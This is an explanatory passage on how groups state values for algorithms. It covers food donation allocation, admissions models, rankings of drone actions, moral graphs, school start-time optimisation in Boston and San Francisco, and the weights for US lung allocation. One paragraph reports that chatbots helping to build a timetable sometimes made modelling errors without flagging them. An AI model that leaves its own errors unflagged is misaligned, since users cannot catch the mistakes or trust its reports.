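For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers call the charity when they have surplus food. A dispatcher chooses a shelter, food pantry or other organisation to receive the food, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day a dispatcher handled more than 100 donations, often choosing whatever was convenient. Twenty percent of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to send more food where the need was greater,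 but its staff were unsure how much extra driving to ask of the volunteers.

The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. The people who eat the food did not take part, and employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them. The researchers chose eight criteria that people had often mentioned in earlier interviews and for which reliable data was available. These included travel time, the poverty rate in the area an organisation serves, and how long ago it last received a donation.

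Each participant first looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary organisations and said which of the two should get a donation. A program then looked for the weights that best explained the answers. It scored each organisation by a weighted sum:

score = b₁ × travel time + b₂ × poverty rate + …

The program assumed that people usually, but not always, pick the organisation with the higher score. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 1 and someone's answers imply weights of −2 for travel time and 1.5 for poverty. A nearby organisation with 0.2 on both criteria scores −0.1. A distant one with 0.6 on travel time and 0.9 on poverty scores 0.15, so the program predicts that this person would send the food there.

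In the next session, participants wrote their own rules. They gave points to different levels of each criterion, tried the rules on a few new pairs and adjusted them. One volunteer realised that he had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, and decided that size should not matter. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 pairs so that the program could learn their weights again.

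Finally, participants compared the learned model with their own rules without knowing which was which. The researchers showed them how well each model predicted their answers to 50 new pairs, and went through the pairs where the models' predictions differed from each other or from the participant's answer. Lee and colleagues report that ten of the 15 people who got this far chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

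For the 14 people with complete answers, the learned models predicted 83% of choices on average and the written rules 78%. The test favoured the learned models because it used the same kind of question that had trained them. Many participants had also trained the learned model last, so it reflected their latest thinking. But one volunteer's learned model predicted 56% of her answers, hardly better than a coin toss, while her rules predicted 80%. The director of a shelter kept his rules even though they predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, so he trusted the rules more than his own case-by-case choices.

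The two methods also brought out different priorities. One member of staff favoured poor areas when she wrote rules, but when she compared pairs she thought about day-to-day operations and favoured short trips. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules may encourage idealistic answers and comparing pairs may encourage realistic ones. Researchers who study constructed preferences would expect this difference. Seeing both models let her choose between them, and she picked the learned one because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

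### Voting among the models

The participants' models then voted on each donation. Every model ranked all the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combined the rankings. With three organisations, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Participants also said how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46% of the vote to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the least influence.

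An invented case shows how much this stage can affect the result. Suppose the staff's models rank organisation X first, Y second and Z last, while all the other models rank Z first, X second and Y last. With 100 votes divided as above, X beats Z by 146 points to 108. If the four groups had equal shares, Z would win by 150 to 125. Z would also win under the original shares if Y closed, by 54 to 46, even though nobody had changed their mind about X or Z. Even after carefully modelling everyone's values, a group still has to make value judgments about whose values count and how to combine them.

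Participants liked the Borda count, and several called it democratic. Three struggled to think of an alternative when the researchers asked for one, so their approval may not mean much.

Voting also removes the need for participants to agree. Most participants saw the other groups' average models only in the last session, after they had chosen their own. Only five people attended the one workshop where participants discussed each other's models. WeBuildAI therefore provides more evidence about people who reflect alone and then see how others differ than about groups that deliberate. Lee and colleagues say that polarised groups might need public discussion as well.

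### What changed at the charity

The staff's understanding of other participants improved most clearly. They had been interpreting the same mission differently, and discovered that some favoured medium-sized organisations and others large ones. They had also assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives. When one employee saw that several volunteers gave as much weight to need as to distance, she wondered whether she had been hearing only from those who complained.

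The groups agreed in part. Every group's average model had distance among its three most important criteria and favoured organisations in greater need. Eight participants were reassured to find that others shared these principles. But the staff gave travel time and the date of the last donation much more weight than the other groups did. Nobody had to resolve this difference, and the researchers do not report that the groups' priorities converged.

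All the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight also became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had found the choices hard to make themselves. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair. Revealing a group's values can damage trust when the disagreement is real, and her lower trust may have been better informed than her earlier trust. These reports come from interviews with people who had volunteered and stayed for most of a year, and the study had no comparison group.

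To see how allocations would change, the researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated over five months in 2018.

| Outcome | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Gini index of inequality (0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
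| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

A Gini index of 0 would mean every organisation received the same number of donations, and 100 would mean one organisation received them all. The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, without longer trips. The result looks like a clear improvement by the charity's own aims, but it comes from a simulation that included only some of the constraints dispatchers face. An employee pointed out that a dispatcher may know which organisation loves peaches and bakes pies with them.

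The comparison also does not isolate the effect of stating values. Dispatchers worked partly from memory and tended to return to organisations they had used recently, so a program that considered every eligible organisation could have done better with many different sets of weights. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, a more equal distribution than the participants' algorithm produced. A better comparison would have been an algorithm that used the same eight criteria but with weights chosen by the charity's managers in an afternoon. If it had produced nearly the same allocations, the year of participation would have mattered for understanding and trust but would hardly have changed who received the food.

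### Models of past admissions

Models can also give a group something to argue about. Ma and colleagues had an assistant discuss university applicants with one person at a time, while Zhang, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberating with AI*, brought together nine students and seven faculty members at a US university. The participants met online in groups of three to five, with students and faculty in separate sessions because of the power difference between them. They used the records of 2,207 applicants to a master's programme between 2013 and 2019.

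Participants decided which of 18 features of an applicant should count and gave their reasons. The researchers included gender and ethnicity, which admissions committees are not allowed to use, because they wanted people to discuss them. Each group then debated the features and settled on a shared list, usually by majority vote. A web tool trained one model on each person's list and another on the group's. It showed the resulting weights and let participants look up anonymous applicants whom a model and the real committee had treated differently. Each screen came with a question to discuss, such as whether participants agreed with the model or the committee, and why.

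The weights in these models mean something different from those at the food charity, because the program calculated them from past committees' decisions. Participants chose the criteria but not the weights. A large weight on grades is evidence that committees favoured applicants with good grades, or with something that tends to accompany good grades. It isn't evidence that the participants approve. The researchers also had no access to essays or recommendation letters. If essays impressed committees, and good writers tended to have high test scores, the model could attribute some of the essays' influence to test scores.

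People who find it hard to state their values in the abstract may find it easier to react to a record of past decisions. A professor who has never thought about how much test scores should count may have a firm opinion after seeing which applicants the scores kept out. Zhang and colleagues found that participants used the models to share their perspectives and discuss how admissions should work in future. The researchers did not measure whether later decisions improved. They had considered judging decisions by graduates' jobs or final grades, but the university did not collect job details and had no data on how rejected applicants later did.

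### Ranking the same options twice

A simpler way to look for an effect on decisions is to have people rank options, discuss the values behind them and rank them again. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 14 experts on autonomous weapons did this online in groups of six and eight. They came from the military, government, industry, research and a non-governmental organisation, and 12 gave usable answers.

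The experts imagined an armed drone that detects movement behind a rock while protecting soldiers who are clearing a road of explosives. They first listed an advantage and a disadvantage of each action the drone might take and ranked the actions. They then marked which of 16 values, such as safety, accountability and human dignity, were relevant to each action and whether the action promoted or threatened them. After discussing their answers, they ranked the actions again.

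| What the drone does | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Detects weapons and only warns the soldiers | 1 | 1 |
| Detects weapons and asks permission to fire | 2 | 2 |
| Identifies enemy fighters with 99% confidence and asks permission to fire | 3 | 3 |
| Detects weapons and fires automatically | 4 | 5 |
| Identifies enemy fighters with 99% confidence and fires automatically | 5 | 4 |
| None of these is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

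Only the two options that involved automatic firing swapped places in the ranking. Most of the experts said they had not changed their ranking or had not meant to. The researchers took this to suggest that the discussion might have influenced people without their noticing, and concluded that discussing values changes preferences.

The design cannot support that conclusion, because people who rank the same options twice often give slightly different answers. The combined ranking added up individual ranks, so when one person swaps two neighbouring options, the gap between those options' totals changes by two points. If the totals were only one point apart, one expert's swap could have produced the whole change. A control group that ranked the options twice without a discussion would show how much the rankings change on their own. A second group that discussed the options without naming any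 values would show whether the values or the conversation made the difference.

The discussion also revealed a disagreement about facts. An expert in computer vision considered 99% confidence too uncertain, while military participants thought it made the system more reliable. A participant who changed her mind about what 99% meant could have changed her ranking without changing her values. This may have been the part of the exercise that most improved understanding, and the experts did learn about each other's perspectives. But they remained divided on whether anyone should deploy such weapons at all.

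An older experiment, *Investigating Value-Based Decision Bias and Mediation*, had the control group that this exercise lacked, though it studied individuals. Students completed a questionnaire about six kinds of value, including religious, social and aesthetic ones, and divided 500,000 dollars among six community programmes, each matching one kind. Both groups favoured the programmes that matched their own values. Before dividing a second sum, one group had to state good and bad points, to make them consider at least two perspectives. They then spread the money more evenly and followed their own values less closely, while the control group's choices continued to match theirs.

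The researchers called this a reduction in bias, but it would count as a failure by the standard of values congruence. Which description is right depends on whether people are deciding for themselves or for others. A patient choosing her own treatment has good reason to follow her own priorities, but someone spending a community's money should probably consider other people's priorities too. The students may also have spread the money because the task made it seem that every programme deserved something.

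### Values cards and a gameboard

At the food charity and in the weapons exercise, researchers supplied most of the vocabulary. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, let people describe their values in their own words, with help from a chatbot. They gave a representative sample of 500 Americans three divisive questions that someone might ask an AI system. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do.

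The chatbot interviewed participants about what an answer should take into account and recorded each value on a card. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the researchers counted something as a value only if it guides a choice and matters for more than practical reasons. For example, people choosing a restaurant for meeting an old friend need it to be open, but they may value a place that allows an intimate conversation. For the question about abortion, the criteria included whether the answer helps the girl find people with more life experience and whether it encourages her to make her own choice without pushing any other agenda. These criteria are easier to apply than a word such as "tradition" or "freedom".

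Participants then compared pairs of values and said which was wiser in that situation. The researchers combined these judgments into a network called the moral graph, which links each value to the ones people considered wiser. Nobody assigned weights, and participants could decide that someone else's value was better than their own. In this respect the procedure is closer to deliberation than the charity's Borda count, in which each model's rankings always reflected its owner's priorities.

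About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% considered the final graph fair even if others had not judged their own value the wisest. Participants also said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them. These are self-reports, and without a comparison group, they may reflect the pleasure of a patient interview as much as the effect of the cards or the votes. The chatbot could also have influenced participants' values, as the assistants did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

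Klingefjord and colleagues also found that values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although nobody had identified these people as experts. That would be an advantage over a simple average if participants recognised the experience behind a value, but they may have preferred values expressed more concretely. The researchers intended the graph as a guide for training AI models but left the training for later work, so the study does not show whether such training would lead to better answers.

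More recent work has returned to small groups. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (2025), Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues tested two workshops about an app for people with the lung disease COPD. The app estimates the risk of a flare-up and advises patients to manage at home, take medication or contact a professional. Three of the researchers' colleagues attended the first workshop. They had trouble naming values and mostly told stories or gave examples. The facilitator translated these into terms such as autonomy and fairness, so the group's list of values was partly the facilitator's work.

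In the second workshop, a pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also had the disease used a gameboard. The researchers had divided each value into measurable parts, such as pain and stress for well-being. Participants chose the three parts that mattered most and placed them on the board, with larger gaps for larger differences in importance. They then put coloured chips on a five-point scale to show which advice was acceptable at each level. They also added shortness of breath, a common symptom of the disease that was missing from the researchers' cards.

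When the participants considered several parts together, they decided that the most cautious advice should always take precedence. If any one part called for a professional, good results on the others could not make up for it. This rule did not use the weights the board had recorded, and a weighted sum cannot express it. The participants also refused to let staff shortages affect the advice, although pressure on the health service was one of the three values they had come to discuss. One participant said the answer might differ for cancer, where shortages are more common. Ziegfeld and colleagues do not yet know how to turn such results into a mathematical model, or how to settle conflicts between patients and insurers.

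The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, writes that small groups can have well-informed, genuine exchanges but represent few people, while referendums and online consultations reach many people with little depth. The three health professionals could hear each other's reasons and invent a rule, but they could not represent everyone with the disease. Klingefjord's 500 participants came much closer to representing a country, but they compared written values instead of talking to one another, so nobody had to answer objections.

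## School timetables in Boston and San Francisco

When a school district changes its start times, thousands of families have to rearrange their mornings, whatever they said in the consultation. Boston used an optimisation tool to redesign its timetable in 2017, and San Francisco did so in 2021. Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin worked on both projects. Boston settled its objectives before families saw a timetable, while officials in San Francisco revised theirs over successive rounds. Boston abandoned its timetable within weeks and San Francisco adopted one, which might suggest, but does not prove, that revising in rounds works better.

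### How start times determine the number of buses

Many American districts stagger their start times so that a bus can drop off students at one school and then collect students for another. Suppose three neighbouring schools need ten buses each. If they all start at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same ten buses may be able to serve all three. If the second school then moved to 7:30, the district would need ten more buses, even though nothing had changed at the other two.

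A planner therefore can't work out the cost of a start time for one school without knowing the times of the others. In *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019), Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin dealt with this by giving every pair of bus trips a score. If one bus can make both trips and the gap between them, g, is shorter than a limit T, the score is:

cost = −(T − g) / T

Otherwise the cost is zero. If T is 30 minutes, the cost is −1 for two trips with no gap between them and −0.5 for two trips 15 minutes apart. The program adds up these costs for every pair of schools and looks for start times with a low total, which usually means buses spend little time waiting or driving empty.

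Boston spent over a tenth of its billion-dollar school budget on transport. The researchers first redesigned the bus routes without changing the school start times, and found that 530 buses could do the work of 650. When they also let the start times of the 125 public schools change, they found that 450 buses would be enough. The district adopted the new routes cautiously, taking 50 buses off the road in 2017 and saving about $5 million a year.

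### What Boston asked the program to do

Boston Public Schools surveyed parents and school staff, who rated every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, on a scale of 1 (worst) to 7 (best). About 2,100 staff and the parents of about 7,500 students responded. Response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students.

Some parents gave high scores to every time and others gave low scores to every time, so the researchers rescaled each person's answers:

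rescaled score = (score − person's lowest score) / (person's highest score − person's lowest score)

Each person's favourite time then scored 1 and their least favourite scored 0. This removed differences in how generously people use a scale, but it also removed differences in how much they cared. Suppose one parent gives 8:00 a 7 and 7:15 a 6, while another gives them 7 and 1. If these are each parent's highest and lowest scores, both end up with 1 for 8:00 and 0 for 7:15, even though an early start might be a minor nuisance for the first parent, while the second could lose her job because of it.

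In the survey, people tended to prefer start times between 8:00 and 8:30, but parents disagreed even within a single school. Raising the average score slightly could require dozens of extra buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. The district therefore stopped trying to maximise it and instead adopted four objectives based on broader aims that had emerged from its consultation.

| Objective | How the researchers measured it | Old timetable | Proposed timetable |
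|---|---|---|---|
| Later starts for teenagers | High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Earlier finishes for young children | Elementary students finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| Priority for special education | Survey score at schools with many special education students | Not reported | Not reported |
| Money for classrooms | Estimated transport savings | None | Up to 18 million dollars |

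The district also wanted to meet these objectives fairly. Starting school early is bad for teenagers' sleep and health, and poorer high school students in Boston were more likely to start early. The program could measure unfairness as the squared difference between two groups' average scores.

To combine the objectives, the program minimised a weighted sum:

total cost = w₁ × bus cost + w₂ × cost of early high school starts + w₃ × cost of late elementary finishes + …

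The district chose the weights, and the researchers tried tens of thousands of combinations. Officials could compare several of the resulting timetables before they picked one, so even in Boston the district did more than set weights and accept the result.

In December 2017, the Boston School Committee voted unanimously for a policy that all future timetables should optimise these criteria. About two weeks later the district shelved the timetable, according to UVA Darden, the University of Virginia business school where Delarue now teaches. UVA Darden reports that the committee approved the new schedule, but Bertsimas and colleagues report that it voted for the criteria. If they are right, the committee agreed unanimously on what a good timetable should achieve, but that agreement did not last once families reacted to an actual timetable.

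### What Boston's families objected to

The proposal changed the start times of 84% of schools, as the law professor Ellen Goodman explains in her Regulatory Review essay *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). Some elementary schools moved from 9:30 to 7:15. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and about 80 testified against it at a meeting where parents held signs reading "Families over algorithms".

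None of the four objectives measured how much a school's start time changed. The program counted moving an elementary school from 9:30 to 7:15 as an improvement if its day had previously ended after 4:00, and it did not count the shift of two and a quarter hours as a loss. The researchers' technical appendix lists limiting change as an option they explored with the district. They could add a penalty whenever a school's new time differed from its current one, and the penalty could increase with the number of minutes.

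The objectives also left out families with children at several schools. The program assigned times to schools, so it could not account for a household that might have to manage three different bus schedules. The researchers had a method for giving partner schools compatible times, which they could perhaps have used for schools that shared many families. MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* adds that the plan did not account for whether parents could get to work on time.

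Other concerns played a part but were outweighed. Parents could give 7:15 a low score in the survey, but outside special education the district had stopped trying to raise those scores. Another concern was fairness between racial groups, and the plan did well on the district's measure of it. Under the old timetable, 39% of white students started between 8:00 and 9:00, and they were the only group for whom this was the most common slot. Under the new one, about 54% of each major group would have started then. But the district had measured whether groups got equally good times, and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a civil rights lawyers' group still opposed the plan because poorer households have less flexibility to adjust to new times.

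Adding a penalty for changing start times would also have been a value judgment. Boston's elementary schools tended to start later in richer neighbourhoods, so keeping those times would also have preserved the advantages they gave. Goodman thinks that families who had worked with an early version of the model might have put stability first, and notes that this would have meant less equity.

Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought people would have agreed the new timetable was better on the whole if they had understood its purpose. Goodman considers that possible, but suggests the changes may have been unacceptable to too many families however officials explained them. The consultation had not shown families how their own schedules would change, so their responses did not reliably predict how they would react.

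Boston did change one policy without a revolt after officials saw what an alternative would cost. Students of every age had been expected to walk up to half a mile to a bus stop. The researchers found that the district could shorten the walk for younger children at very little cost, and the district changed the rule, K-12 Dive reports. Most students now walk no more than a fifth of a mile. Officials presumably never wanted young children to walk further than necessary, but they had not known how little a shorter walk would cost.

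### Ticking constraints in San Francisco

In 2019, California passed a law barring middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools from starting before 8:30. San Francisco had to comply by autumn 2022. Its schools had been starting at up to 18 different times. In December 2020, the district's chief of operations asked Delarue for help.

Delarue and Martin, now working with Zhen Lian, looked for timetables that were good enough on transport instead of a single best one. They used a much simpler approximation of bus costs, which cut the time needed to produce a timetable to tens of seconds, from 30 minutes in Boston. One computer would need about two months to produce 3,000 timetables at 30 minutes each, but only about a day at 30 seconds each.

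The researchers generated a few thousand reasonable timetables and built a tool in a Google spreadsheet. Officials ticked boxes to impose constraints, and the tool showed the best timetables that met them. An official who wanted no elementary school in one neighbourhood to start at 7:50 could tick that box, see how bus costs changed and decide whether the constraint was worth keeping. Officials could also compare how much each timetable would disrupt existing routines, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the society that published the study.

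Ticking a box still states a value explicitly, but nobody had to decide how many minutes of a teenager's sleep would justify adding a bus. Officials could also withdraw a constraint once they saw what they would have to give up to meet it, which is harder after a public vote.

By April 2021, the district had assigned its schools to three start times: 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. Many neighbouring elementary schools would finish at the same time, so that their teachers could train together. The new times took effect in August at all 133 schools and saved nearly $5.5 million a year in transport costs.

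### Why waiting for each other slows people down

Lian describes the starting position as a "chicken-and-egg dilemma". Officials understand the objectives and constraints but can't solve the problem, while researchers can solve it but don't know enough about the policy. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin model two teams that depend on each other's progress. They conclude that reducing this dependence matters more than making either team faster.

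Suppose a timetable takes ten rounds of revision, and in each round the researchers need a week to produce a new version and officials need a week to consider it. The project takes 20 weeks. If the researchers work twice as fast, it takes 15. If officials can instead produce eight of the ten versions themselves with a spreadsheet, those eight rounds take a week each and the project takes 12.

The two improvements are hard to separate in practice, because the researchers needed a fast algorithm to fill the spreadsheet with timetables. The model also concerns how quickly the teams make progress. Officials who can try more timetables in a month may find a better one, but they may also settle sooner on one that suits them but that parents dislike.

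The researchers say the officials faced objectives that were "not even well-defined, let alone prioritized". The officials may have known what they wanted but never needed to express it as a constraint. For example, the head of a transport office may know that two schools should not finish at the same time, but mention it only when a timetable has them do so. Or the officials may have had no view about a trade-off until they saw it. As with the clinic board's minimum saving, an observer would find it hard to tell which was true.

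### What parents thought a year later

In spring 2022, the San Francisco school district invited all families and staff at its elementary and K-8 (kindergarten to eighth grade) schools to take a three-minute survey (SFUSD, 2022). The questions covered which of the three start times they preferred, how much start times mattered to them when choosing a school, and how well the current times were working. One purpose was to help decide whether to change any start times from 2024–25. The district did not invite families at its high schools, although the law was meant to help teenagers.

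The researchers say the survey covered about 27,000 parents and staff, and INFORMS reports that a majority approved of the changes. Patel's student poster, *Surprise?* (2023), analyses 6,304 responses, 531 of which left the satisfaction question blank. Both numbers could be correct if 27,000 people were invited, which would mean that fewer than a quarter replied.

On a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), the average in Patel's analysis was 3.26, slightly above neutral.

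| Start time the family got | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

People's satisfaction with the timetable depended heavily on whether they got the time they wanted, and a group of families were quite unhappy, which the average doesn't show. Satisfaction also fell by about 0.03 points for each minute later that a school started. If that rate held throughout, moving a school to the next slot, 50 minutes later, would lower satisfaction by about 1.5 points.

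Response rates ranged from under 10% at some schools to almost 50% at others. Patel adjusted the average to match the district's mix of races, schools and students with special needs, which changed it by no more than 0.04 points. The result is therefore less likely to depend on which of these groups replied, but the adjustment can't correct for contented parents within each group ignoring the survey. Parents at schools with higher response rates were in fact slightly less satisfied.

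Even with a perfect response rate, the survey would provide little evidence about the effect of revising in rounds. The questions were about start times, and people could have been just as satisfied with the same timetable if officials had specified every weight in advance. Parents had also had most of a school year to adapt, while Boston's families had no time to do so because the district withdrew their timetable before anyone had tried it.

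### Whether revising in rounds made the difference

The cities differed in much more than the way officials used the tool.

| | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the change | The district's own priorities | A state law with a deadline |
| Schools at the time | Open, with start times mostly unchanged since 1990 | Teaching online because of the pandemic |
| Time from timetable to planned start | About nine months | About four months |
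| Earliest new start | 7:15 or earlier | 7:50 |
| Time to compute a timetable | About 30 minutes | Tens of seconds |

San Francisco officials could tell angry parents that the old timetable was about to become illegal. Boston's officials could keep their old timetable, so opponents had a reason to organise against the change. San Francisco's families also had less of a routine to protect, since their children had spent the 2020–21 school year at home. Delarue calls this an opportunity to start with a clean slate. Short notice alone can't explain the different outcomes, because San Francisco seems to have given families less notice than Boston did.

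The researchers also knew from Boston, before they started, that disruption could make a timetable fail. A planner who took only that lesson to San Francisco could have penalized disruption from the beginning, specified every weight in advance and perhaps avoided most of the trouble. Part of the success in San Francisco may therefore be due to a better list of criteria.

It is also unclear who revised the timetables in San Francisco. Most accounts of the project describe officials using the tool, but Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) write in *Let's Have a Conversation* that principals and parents used interactive tools as well. If only officials revised them, San Francisco's families, much like Boston's, learned their new times after someone else had finished exploring the options. Revising in rounds could then have helped officials find a timetable that families would tolerate, but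 families would not have worked through the trade-offs themselves.

Researchers could run a fairer test without changing any bus routes. They would give two similar committees in one district the same data, list of criteria and number of hours. One committee would agree on weights before seeing any timetable, and the other would revise its constraints as it went along. Parents would then say which timetable they would rather have, without knowing which committee had produced it.

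Drossman and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with simulated people. They reduced the San Francisco problem to ten schools and three start times, which leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible timetables. Language models played principals, parents and transport officials in nearly 3,500 conversations with an AI agent that could run optimisation software. Each simulated person had a hidden utility function, a formula that scored every timetable, but described their wishes in ordinary language. For example, the principal of Everett Middle School worried about disrupting pupils and staff and did not want an earlier start.

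The conversations ended with the highest-scoring timetable 65% of the time. When the agent had to propose a timetable after a single message, it found the best one only 17% of the time, even though the simulated person tried to include everything relevant. A person who writes "try not to change things too much" hasn't said how much change is too much, but can explain when they see a second or third proposal.

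This is good evidence that rounds help people communicate preferences they already have, at least if the language models behave enough like people. The design can't test whether rounds improve those preferences, because each simulated person's formula, and therefore the best timetable, was fixed before the conversation began. A real principal might at first refuse to start any earlier, learn that this would force an elementary school to start at 7:50, and decide that starting ten minutes earlier would be acceptable. The timetable she ended up with would score worse against her original preferences.

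The experiment also gives a reason to be careful about which system translates people's wishes into mathematics. General-purpose chatbots that wrote their own code sometimes made modelling errors without flagging them. An agent with purpose-built tools avoided some of these errors and reached good timetables in fewer exchanges, although its advantage shrank with newer models. Such errors are hard for users to catch, since a principal who sees that her school starts at 8:40 can't easily tell whether the program misread what she said about other schools' start times.

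### Drawing school zones by reacting to maps

San Francisco has also tried to revise in rounds how it assigns children to schools. In 2011, the district introduced an algorithm that matched children to schools using their families' ranked choices. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021) identifies four groups of values the algorithm was supposed to serve, including equity and diversity, and community and continuity. Although these values were stated, the system did not achieve them because its designers had made wrong assumptions about how families would behave. By 2018, the school board had voted to replace it. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) explains that families' choices were segregated by race and income, so an algorithm that followed them could not produce diverse classrooms.

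In December 2020, the board approved a plan to divide the city into zones, each with several schools, and let families choose within their zone. The plan did not set the zone boundaries. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo describe how they have been helping the district draw them for a policy scheduled to begin in the 2026–27 school year.

They found that no map could meet all the constraints the district wanted, such as an identical racial balance in every zone. Staff therefore had to decide which constraints to relax and by how much. Few people can say in advance whether zones should be allowed to differ by 5 or 15 percentage points in their share of poor students, because the answer depends on how a tighter limit would affect travel or the shape of the zones.

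The researchers alternate between two steps. First, people look at maps and say what they want to change, which may mean adding a constraint, adjusting a limit or measuring something differently. Then the program searches for new maps that satisfy the revised constraints. The researchers have also built an interactive tool that uses language models to link the steps, so people can express a constraint in ordinary words. For example, "Keep my neighbourhood together" could become a rule that certain blocks must share a zone. As with the timetables, someone should check that the rule matches what the person meant.

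The researchers simulated which schools families would choose under each map and where their children would be assigned. Of the maps they compared, only those with six or seven zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of historically underserved students attending them. A map with 18 zones did worse on diversity but substantially increased the share of children assigned to a school within half a mile of home. Someone who wants both diversity and a short walk to school learns from these maps that the two conflict in San Francisco, which she could not have worked out from her values alone.

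The alternative is to use weights from a survey directly. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025), which covers a project in another large district, lists as a limitation that the team did only limited exploration of how its survey-derived weights affected the results. Without that exploration, a school board can't tell whether a boundary reflects a strong public preference or would have moved if a survey question had been worded differently.

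Revising in rounds has a related problem. A person who sees the 18-zone map first may come to regard a short walk as normal and resist giving it up. As with the order of questions in the proposed health insurance trial, researchers could check for this by showing some people the six-zone map first and others the 18-zone map, then comparing the constraints each group ends up with.

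## Weights for allocating donor lungs in the United States

When donor lungs become available, a committee has no time to discuss who should receive them, so a rule written in advance has to set the order of patients. In the US, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes these rules. On 9 March 2023, it replaced its categories of lung patients with a points score, which meant it had to state how much each criterion should count.

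Under the old rules, the computer divided candidates into zones around the donor's hospital and went through the zones in order. Within a category, such as adults in the nearest zone, it ranked people by their lung allocation score. This score combined urgency, based on how long a candidate would probably survive over the next year without a transplant, with expected survival in the first year after one. Urgency counted twice as much as survival after the transplant. A candidate just outside a zone's boundary ranked below those inside it, even if she was much sicker. The new composite allocation score adds up points for urgency, survival, distance and other criteria, so a very sick candidate can rank above a nearer one.

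### The weights implied by the old rules

The network first asked RTI International, a research firm, to find a points score that approximated the old rankings. The committee could use it as a baseline, and as a fallback if people could not agree on anything new. Alcorn's *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (2020), written for UNOS, the non-profit that ran the network, reports the results. In this score, distance had 81% of the weight, urgency 7%, blood type 5%, age 4% and survival after transplant 3%.

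The 81% figure depends on comparing a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which may be too far for a transplant to be feasible. If points fell evenly with distance, which is a simplification, a candidate at the donor's hospital would get only about 9 points more than one 500 nautical miles away. With 500 nautical miles as the maximum, distance would have about 33% of the weight. Alcorn notes that with less extreme distances, distance's weight was far below 81% but still larger than any other.

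A weighted sum also describes rules that put zones first poorly, because in a weighted sum enough urgency can always make up for distance. The rules could behave roughly as if distance deserved 81% of the weight without anyone believing that it did. The inferred age weights measured how much age counted but not whom it favoured. They were nearly identical for adult and child donors, even though adults came before children when the donor was an adult and children came first when the donor was a child.

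Alcorn's *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project* (2020) reports that the committee found no relationship between the distance lungs travelled and recipients' survival, possibly because hospitals already refuse lungs that would arrive too late. The committee therefore treated distance as a matter of cost and effort, not as a danger to recipients that could justify a heavy weight. Under Herbert Simon's distinction between facts and values, whether long journeys damage lungs and shorten lives is a question of fact, which should be checked against evidence.

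### Comparing criteria two at a time

The committee next asked people involved in transplants what the weights should be. It used the analytic hierarchy process, a method of paired comparisons that is also used in some values exercises for patients. For each pair of criteria, participants say which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important).

Suppose someone thinks that urgency counts twice as much as survival and six times as much as proximity, and that survival counts three times as much as proximity. Each number in this table is the weight of the criterion on the left divided by the weight of the criterion at the top.

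| | Urgency | Survival | Proximity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Proximity | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.1 |

One way to calculate the weights is to multiply the three numbers in each row and take the cube root, which gives 2.29, 1.14 and 0.38. Dividing each by their total, 3.82, gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

These answers are consistent because 2 × 3 = 6. Suppose the same person instead says that urgency counts only three times as much as proximity, and keeps her other two answers. The weights become 0.53 for urgency, 0.33 for survival and 0.14 for proximity, which match none of her three answers. Urgency has 1.6 times the weight of survival instead of twice, and 3.8 times the weight of proximity instead of three times.

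If she says instead that proximity is twice as important as urgency, her answers are circular. Survival then gets the largest weight, 0.38, and urgency gets 0.33, although she said that urgency was twice as important as survival. The calculation produces weights from any set of answers, so an analyst has to check the answers themselves to see whether the weights describe a settled view.

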